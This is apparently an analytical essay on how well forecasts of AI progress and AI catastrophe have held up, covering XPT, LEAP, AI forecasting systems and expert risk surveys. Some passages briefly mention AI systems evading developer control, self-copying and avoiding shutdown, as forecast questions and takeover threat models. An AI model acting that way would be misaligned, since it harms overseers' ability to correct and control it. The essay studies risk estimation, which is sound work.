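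*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces how a failure could spread, get past attempts to stop it and leave people unable to recover, but gives no probability of extinction. Engineers who study failures in this way often score each one by how often it occurs and how easily people detect it, but the paper gives no calibrated scores of this kind. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as what AI can do minus people's capacity to control it, and warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A gap of 3 would therefore have no definite meaning, and nobody could convert it into a probability of disaster. The analysis can still show which safeguards to test.

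### Conditional trees

A conditional tree keeps the paths that a chain leaves out. Each branch point is a question, and the forecaster estimates the final risk after both a yes and a no. The overall probability of a catastrophe C, given a question Q, is

P(C) = P(Q) × P(C | Q) + P(not Q) × P(C | not Q).

Suppose Q is whether an AI system will evade its developer's control for at least a month before 2030. A forecaster gives this a 20 per cent chance, and puts the risk of a later catastrophe at 15 per cent if the answer is "yes" and 2.5 per cent if it is "no". The total risk is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 5 per cent. In Carlsmith's chain, a "no" at any step adds nothing to the total, whereas here the "no" branch supplies two of the five percentage points.

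The tree also shows which questions are worth asking. The answer to this one would move the forecast from 5 per cent to either 15 or 2.5 per cent. A question would be of little use if the forecast stayed near 5 per cent whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed AI experts to find questions whose answers would shift a forecast. Once 2030 arrives, people can score the 20 per cent forecast, but the 15 and 2.5 per cent will still be judgements.

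### When the model itself may be wrong

The same formula works when the question is whether the model is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used it to show that the chance of a flaw in a risk calculation can be larger than the risk it reports. Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000:

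- If the model is right: 0.99 × 1 in a million = 0.99 in a million.
- If the model is wrong: 0.01 × 1 in 1,000 = 10 in a million.

The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the model's figure a thousand times smaller would barely change the total, because the second line alone contributes 10 in a million. The effect is much weaker for larger risks. If Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a bad argument, and the risk would be 20 per cent if it does, the total rises only to 6.5 per cent.

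The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, also thinks that such errors often dominate estimates of unlikely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the forecaster has to guess. Past errors can guide that guess. *NEOMOD 3* was out by a factor of about four for 10-metre asteroids, and Williams and colleagues were out by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. Both had far more data than anyone has on AI catastrophes. Anyone who calculates a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe would need good evidence that such calculations almost never fail.

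## Checking the record of resolved forecasts about AI

The best evidence of how often AI forecasts fail comes from questions that have resolved. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

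AI progress surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
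| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. When they forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

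Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the recent trend will continue. If a forecast is informative only when it beats a simple baseline, most individuals in the XPT did not make informative forecasts. The choice of questions favoured the rules somewhat, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would do worse on questions where something does change.

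The median forecast was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend.

Taking the median of several forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but it keeps any error that most people share. In an invented example, five people guess a benchmark score that turns out to be 60. If they guess 50, 55, 62, 70 and 75, the median is off by 2 points, while the average person is off by 8.4. If every guess is 30 points lower, the median is off by 28 and the average person by 27.6, so the median has no advantage. On AI benchmarks, most people erred on the same side, so taking the median did not remove the error they shared.

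### The forecasts that resolved in 2025 and 2026

More results have since come in from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and other sources. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025, reviewed many of them, including several forecasts he had gotten wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated the pace, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

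| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
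| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. Todd's forecast on this measure, 6 hours by the end of 2026, looked about right in October. Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were among the bolder ones on the panel, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Only the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score 60 per cent or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and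 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Most forecasters were right about the question in the last row. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal, and it did. This is a real success for people who also expected rapid progress in AI, since they might easily have assumed that the economy would change just as fast. But it is weaker evidence of skill, because anyone who used the no-change rule would also have been right.

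### A famous mathematics problem

The most striking miss was about when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (a famous problem with a $1 million prize). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution, and a computer had checked it.

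Being wrong by 28 years sounds hopeless, but the date makes the error look stranger than it was. Suppose a researcher thinks the solution is equally likely to come in any year until it comes, with even odds of its arriving by 2054. That researcher gives it about a 4 per cent chance of arriving by September 2026. Other forecasters were not far from this:

- In a LEAP survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6 per cent in the first year.
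- Todd gave 7 per cent for a solution by December 2027.
- In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave 5 per cent for a solution that year, according to Alexander.

All four are about equally surprising, and a calibrated forecaster should see a surprise that large about one time in 20. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, but a single event still provides only one test of their calibration.

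The LEAP answer also shows how a long deadline can hide an error about timing. As a yes-or-no forecast, 60 per cent gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but an expert who expected the solution in 2026 and one who expected it in 2039 could both have given that answer.

### Questions that can resolve early in only one direction

A list of misses drawn up before the deadlines have passed can be misleading. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 40 events a 30 per cent chance each of happening by then, about 12 will happen. If three of them happen by the end of 2026, only those three questions will have resolved, and the forecaster's "30 per cent" events will seem to always come true.

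Todd published the review in October, when forecasts for the end of 2026 were still two months from resolving. The review could therefore count forecasts that had already proved too low, but not those that would prove too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

This means that a simple count of misses exaggerates how one-sided they are. A forecast of 32 per cent on FrontierMath will still be far too low in December, because the best score so far can't fall. But some forecasts whose deadlines have passed were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. The best score was 72 per cent when forecasters answered, and many of them expected it to end the year near 90, but it ended at around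 80.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within about three years, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, first estimated that its measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 per cent, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Company revenue, however, has grown faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

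Events moved at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, which is much closer than most forecasters came. The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Its being somewhat too fast therefore surprised them less than it would have surprised someone who thought events equally likely to run faster or slower than the scenario.

### One surprise or many

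The outcomes of most of these questions share a cause. If AI progress in general speeds up, mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue are all likely to beat the forecasts, so it would be a mistake to count each miss as a separate failure.

The four AI outcomes in the XPT show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the experts' forecasts would fit the results about 65 times as well. If instead the other three always happen when the least likely one does, the chance of all four is the chance of the Olympiad result, which was 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. The experts' forecasts then fit less than four times as well. The true ratio is somewhere in between, and four outcomes are too few to tell exactly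 where.

Todd attributes the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Todd therefore often chose a number halfway between the two.

In a simple version of that choice, a forecaster thinks the fast and slow trends are equally likely. Each of ten milestones has a 90 per cent chance under the fast trend and a 10 per cent chance under the slow one, so the right forecast for each is 50 per cent. If the milestones were ten independent coin tosses, the chance of nine or more happening would be about 1 per cent. The actual chance is 37 per cent, because nine or more happen most of the time under the fast trend. Seeing nine of the ten happen is therefore good evidence that the fast trend was real, but almost no evidence that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

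Todd also describes a mistake that had nothing to do with luck. When progress follows a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Todd had been treating it more like a rise from 10 to 12. Anyone who makes this mistake will forecast too low a score on every new benchmark, whichever trend turns out to be right.

The timing of the misses also counts against a single surprise. Forecasters who were too low in the XPT had three years to adjust before LEAP's questions, but were too low again on many of them. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, but notes that some experts doubt there is any special problem. A single surprise could explain one bad round, but people who meet the same surprise several times should start to expect it. Todd did start to expect it, and reports that forecasts made after the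 end of 2025 were more accurate.

The misses are far too closely related to count as dozens of separate failures, but forecasters as a group seem to have been slow to learn from them. This fault is an old one, though not all forecasters share it. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists and credits them with predicting the AI revolution that "nobody" saw coming.

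### Forecasts of harm and policy

Nearly all the AI forecasts resolved so far are about what AI can do and how much money it makes. None of the XPT's resolved AI questions was about harm.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. Nardo (2026) sorts its claims by subject in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. The claims about what AI would be able to do were much more accurate than the claims about society. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they worked through problems, and then to act as agents. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, which came but was smaller than feared, and thought the internet would split into separate ideological worlds, which it didn't. He now thinks his prediction that AI persuasion would shift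 people's political views was "probably just wrong".

*AI 2027* has a similar pattern. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and their computing power together under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo thinks the difference comes from method. People who forecast capabilities well often did it by extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic graph, even when the result sounded like science fiction. There is no such line for whether the US and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. This explanation seems right, and it matters more each year because governments now have more influence on what happens with AI than they did in 2021.

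Still, the two scenarios can't show whether forecasts of harm are calibrated, because they are a small sample, mostly from one person, and neither attached a probability to each claim. They do hint at the direction of error, since Kokotajlo expected too much from AI propaganda and persuasion, whereas most people expected too little from AI capabilities. Doubling every forecast of harm because forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks would have made Kokotajlo's errors worse.

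Some policy questions have resolved, including whether the US government would have Anthropic designated as a supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (yes). Metaculus used that question in a forecasting tournament but reports the tournament's scores by question type (yes-or-no, numerical or multiple-choice), not by subject, so the published results don't show how well anyone forecasts AI policy.

Harm forecasts should get a better test in 2027, when the FBI publishes its total for 2026 cybercrime losses and LEAP's forecasts for that year can be scored.

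### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now make many forecasts themselves. If they are as good as the best human forecasters, anyone could get a thousand careful forecasts about AI risk within a day, so it matters which questions their record covers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no system had done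 before.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes three main complaints:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. The institute itself warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.
- Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although working in teams and updating are a large part of what makes superforecasters good.
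- The AI systems can see market prices for some questions and may just be copying them. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The third complaint has independent support. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including superforecasters and AI models, with someone who repeats the market price. Of the forecasters, 442 did worse, and none was demonstrably better.

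Good Judgment's counterexample is less convincing. Before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100 per cent scores only slightly better than one of 92 per cent, and under the logarithmic rule a single wrong forecast at 100 per cent brings an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

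Profits would be better evidence that a system forecasts better than the market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A system couldn't do that by copying market prices. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

The comparison that Metaculus runs avoids most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answer new questions during the same season as the AI systems, can discuss them with one another and have three days for each. The AI systems cannot see their answers. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is

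100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores below, which are listed with what each implies about the probability the AI team typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Season | AI team's score | AI team's probability relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
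| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The 2026 differences could easily be due to chance. Good Judgment said the professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which was fair for most earlier seasons but no longer is. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

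Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, are similar. An AI system came third in the spring of 2026. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, as de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second, and no AI had won the Cup before.

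### Whether their skill extends to AI

AI forecasters achieved this record on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Typical questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no".

Expecting little change usually works well on such questions. Metaculus tells the systems it runs itself that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for forecasting petrol prices, but poor advice for forecasting a benchmark on which the best score has doubled in a year.

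This may be why the 5 per cent forecast for a Millennium Prize problem came from AI systems as well as people. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. One missed forecast at 5 per cent is weak evidence, but it fits earlier research on people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises findings that skill in one subject does not necessarily transfer to another, and that even experts often forecast their own subject badly.

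Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute could, with little effort, publish separate scores for questions about AI capabilities, AI policy and everything else. It would be useful to know, for example, if a system matched professional forecasters on petrol prices but predicted AI benchmarks less accurately than a straight-line extrapolation.

### Accuracy over many years

Most of the resolved forecasts above covered three years or less, while the best-known AI risk estimates run to 2050 or 2100. A small error about the rate of progress causes a forecast error that grows quickly with time. If a forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to double every six months and it doubles every four months, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2 after one year and by a factor of 32 after five.

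Few studies have followed forecasts for long enough to measure how accuracy declines. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that they reveal little about how well people can forecast that far ahead. Most were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and it was often hard to tell how difficult the questions had been. This lack of evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible.

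*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses better data. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists gave probabilities for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had not helped in the short run.

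Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and only a few might try. AI is close to the opposite case. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which is not promising for long-range AI forecasts if accuracy falls fastest where experts lack a short-run advantage.

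### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

Karger and colleagues wrote in their original proposal that long-term debates about existential risk were likely to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. Short-run accuracy might have supplied one, because if the people who were right about 2024 mostly agreed about 2100, everyone else would have a reason to listen to them.

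The Forecasting Research Institute used the 38 resolved questions to test whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of those risks.

This counts equally against the sceptics' popular argument that worried experts can be dismissed because better forecasters are calmer, and the worried side's popular argument that people who foresaw recent progress have proved themselves right about extinction.

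It is weaker evidence that no link exists. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the reliability is 0.3 for short-run accuracy and 0.8 for beliefs about risk. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95 per cent of the time, so the researchers could easily have missed it. The participants were also a fairly uniform group. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which leaves little difference in skill to compare with anything.

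Many of the 38 questions were about hydrogen, carbon capture or weapons, and there is no obvious reason why someone who forecasts those well should know more about AI in 2100. On many short-run questions, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, so the outcomes give little reason to favour either group's view on extinction, where they disagreed strongly.

Questions on which experts and superforecasters disagree are more useful, and the next set resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If it happens, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. AI has moved faster since 2022 than either group expected, so Bostrom's affirmation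 now looks more likely than it did. But a forecaster who was right about when such systems would arrive could be wrong about whether people would survive them.

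## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can be tested

None of the well-known long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe has reached its deadline, and most deadlines are decades away. Until then, people can compare the forecasts with one another and work out what evidence would show that a forecast is bad.

Two sets of forecasts come from the XPT and LEAP, the panels whose short-run forecasts have partly resolved. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method. The experts rated risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings.

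The newest estimates come from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

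| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned people; 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None | 5% |
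| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies) | 2050 | 2% (1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid) |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe | 2050 | 6% (single models from 1.5% to 7.5%) |
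| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | Same as for the AI researchers | None | 10% |

The question Kauk used covers much more than extinction, because people could permanently lose power over their future without anyone dying. It also has no deadline, so a model's answer of "10 per cent" could refer to this century or the next thousand years.

The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, is for the mildest event. An AI-driven financial loss of $100 billion would count, as would severe damage to democratic norms. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. That implies about a 16 per cent chance by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold is much lower for deaths and the same for financial damage. The Delphi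 experts gave higher probabilities than that to at least two of their 24 individual risks, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers or states (16.6 per cent). They may have been thinking mostly of intangible harms, which LEAP's question leaves out, or the two panels may disagree.

The 21.5 per cent figure is also a mean, while the other figures in the table are medians. A few high answers can raise a mean substantially. Among the 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but this measures uncertainty about the average belief among such experts. Recruiting more experts would narrow the interval even if all of them were wrong. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that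 small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below 10 per cent.

Only the XPT, LEAP and AIRO asked about roughly the same event, an AI catastrophe. The XPT figures come from a later summary by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
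| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Estimates for the same event by 2050 still differ by a factor of eight. LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's were, although AI progressed faster in the four years between the surveys than most forecasters had expected. The most likely explanation is that the institute recruited different experts. If so, the choice of panel affects the estimate more than four years of news about AI does.

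LEAP's experts put only 0.3 of their 5 percentage points of probability before 2030, so nearly all of the risk they expect falls too late for anyone to score their forecasts soon.

### What the AI models' agreement is worth

The language models in Kauk's survey agreed with one another far more than people do. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the AI researchers. Newer models agreed even more closely.

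Agreement among 241 independent judges would be impressive, but these judges learned from much of the same text. About 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two.

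More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7 per cent for the cheapest models to about 13 per cent for the most expensive. This may only be because the more expensive models absorbed more of what worried people have written, so it doesn't show that better forecasters give higher estimates of the risk. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty ranges, mostly by raising the upper end.

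Each model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits a short rationale with its forecast, and the system repeats this weekly. The institute justifies using the models by their accuracy on its benchmark of short-run questions. Because the models search the web, they can find the forecasts from LEAP, the XPT and Kauk, so AIRO isn't an independent check on any of them. Its main advantage is that it can answer far more questions than people can, including conditional ones. For example, the models' forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the condition that AI progress over the next six months matched each model's own upper-quartile forecast.

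### Eight weeks of argument

If one side in the debate had simply missed the other's best arguments, discussion should have reduced the disagreement. The 2023 collaboration tested this with two groups. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

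| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Similarly, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT did little to change the forecasts of either experts or superforecasters.

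The gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent shows how far apart informed people can remain after a long conversation. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't represent opinion in general.

Surprisingly, they agreed about the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

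- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The median member of the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed and which bad outcome to expect.

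The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two sides by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

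The remaining disagreement comes from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A record of how such arguments had turned out in other fields might help to settle how much to trust them, but nobody in the project had one.

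### Percentages and odds

An estimate can also depend on how the question is asked. In the XPT's public survey, 912 college graduates gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2 per cent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

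Most of these people clearly had no stable probability in mind. The cause of the change is less clear, because the follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together. Someone who has just read that a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president may choose a similar number for anything that seems far-fetched. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two causes by showing one group the same rare events as percentages and another group more common events as odds.

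An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's own participants, because the experts already had views on AI and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If the odds format cut the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall to about 1 in 260,000. Asking a few dozen superforecasters in both formats would be a cheap and valuable experiment.

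Wording also affects experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey, asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years. Both questions measure how the event's probability rises over time, but the survey reports that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. It dealt with this by averaging the two.

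The public's answers to percentage questions can also vary a lot. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimated that US adults' median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from AI was 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. The XPT's public estimates of what sounds like the same risk were 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million. The samples and questions differed, but it would be unwise to rely on any one of these numbers alone.

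*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting small risks as expected frequencies and warns against comparing odds with different denominators. Readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. A common denominator avoids this. The XPT's superforecasters expect extinction from AI in 38 out of 10,000 futures like ours, and its experts expect it in 300. Presenting the estimates this way makes them easier to compare but doesn't make them more accurate.

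### How many forecasts expose an overestimate

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent and another at 1 in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better track record would be no reason to trust the first forecaster, since someone can score well on ordinary questions while hugely overestimating the probability of rare events. They call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

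Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F reports every probability exactly. G does the same, except that it reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance that F outscores G under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

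These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so F might score worse only because F's questions were harder. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and luck on those 99 would cancel out.

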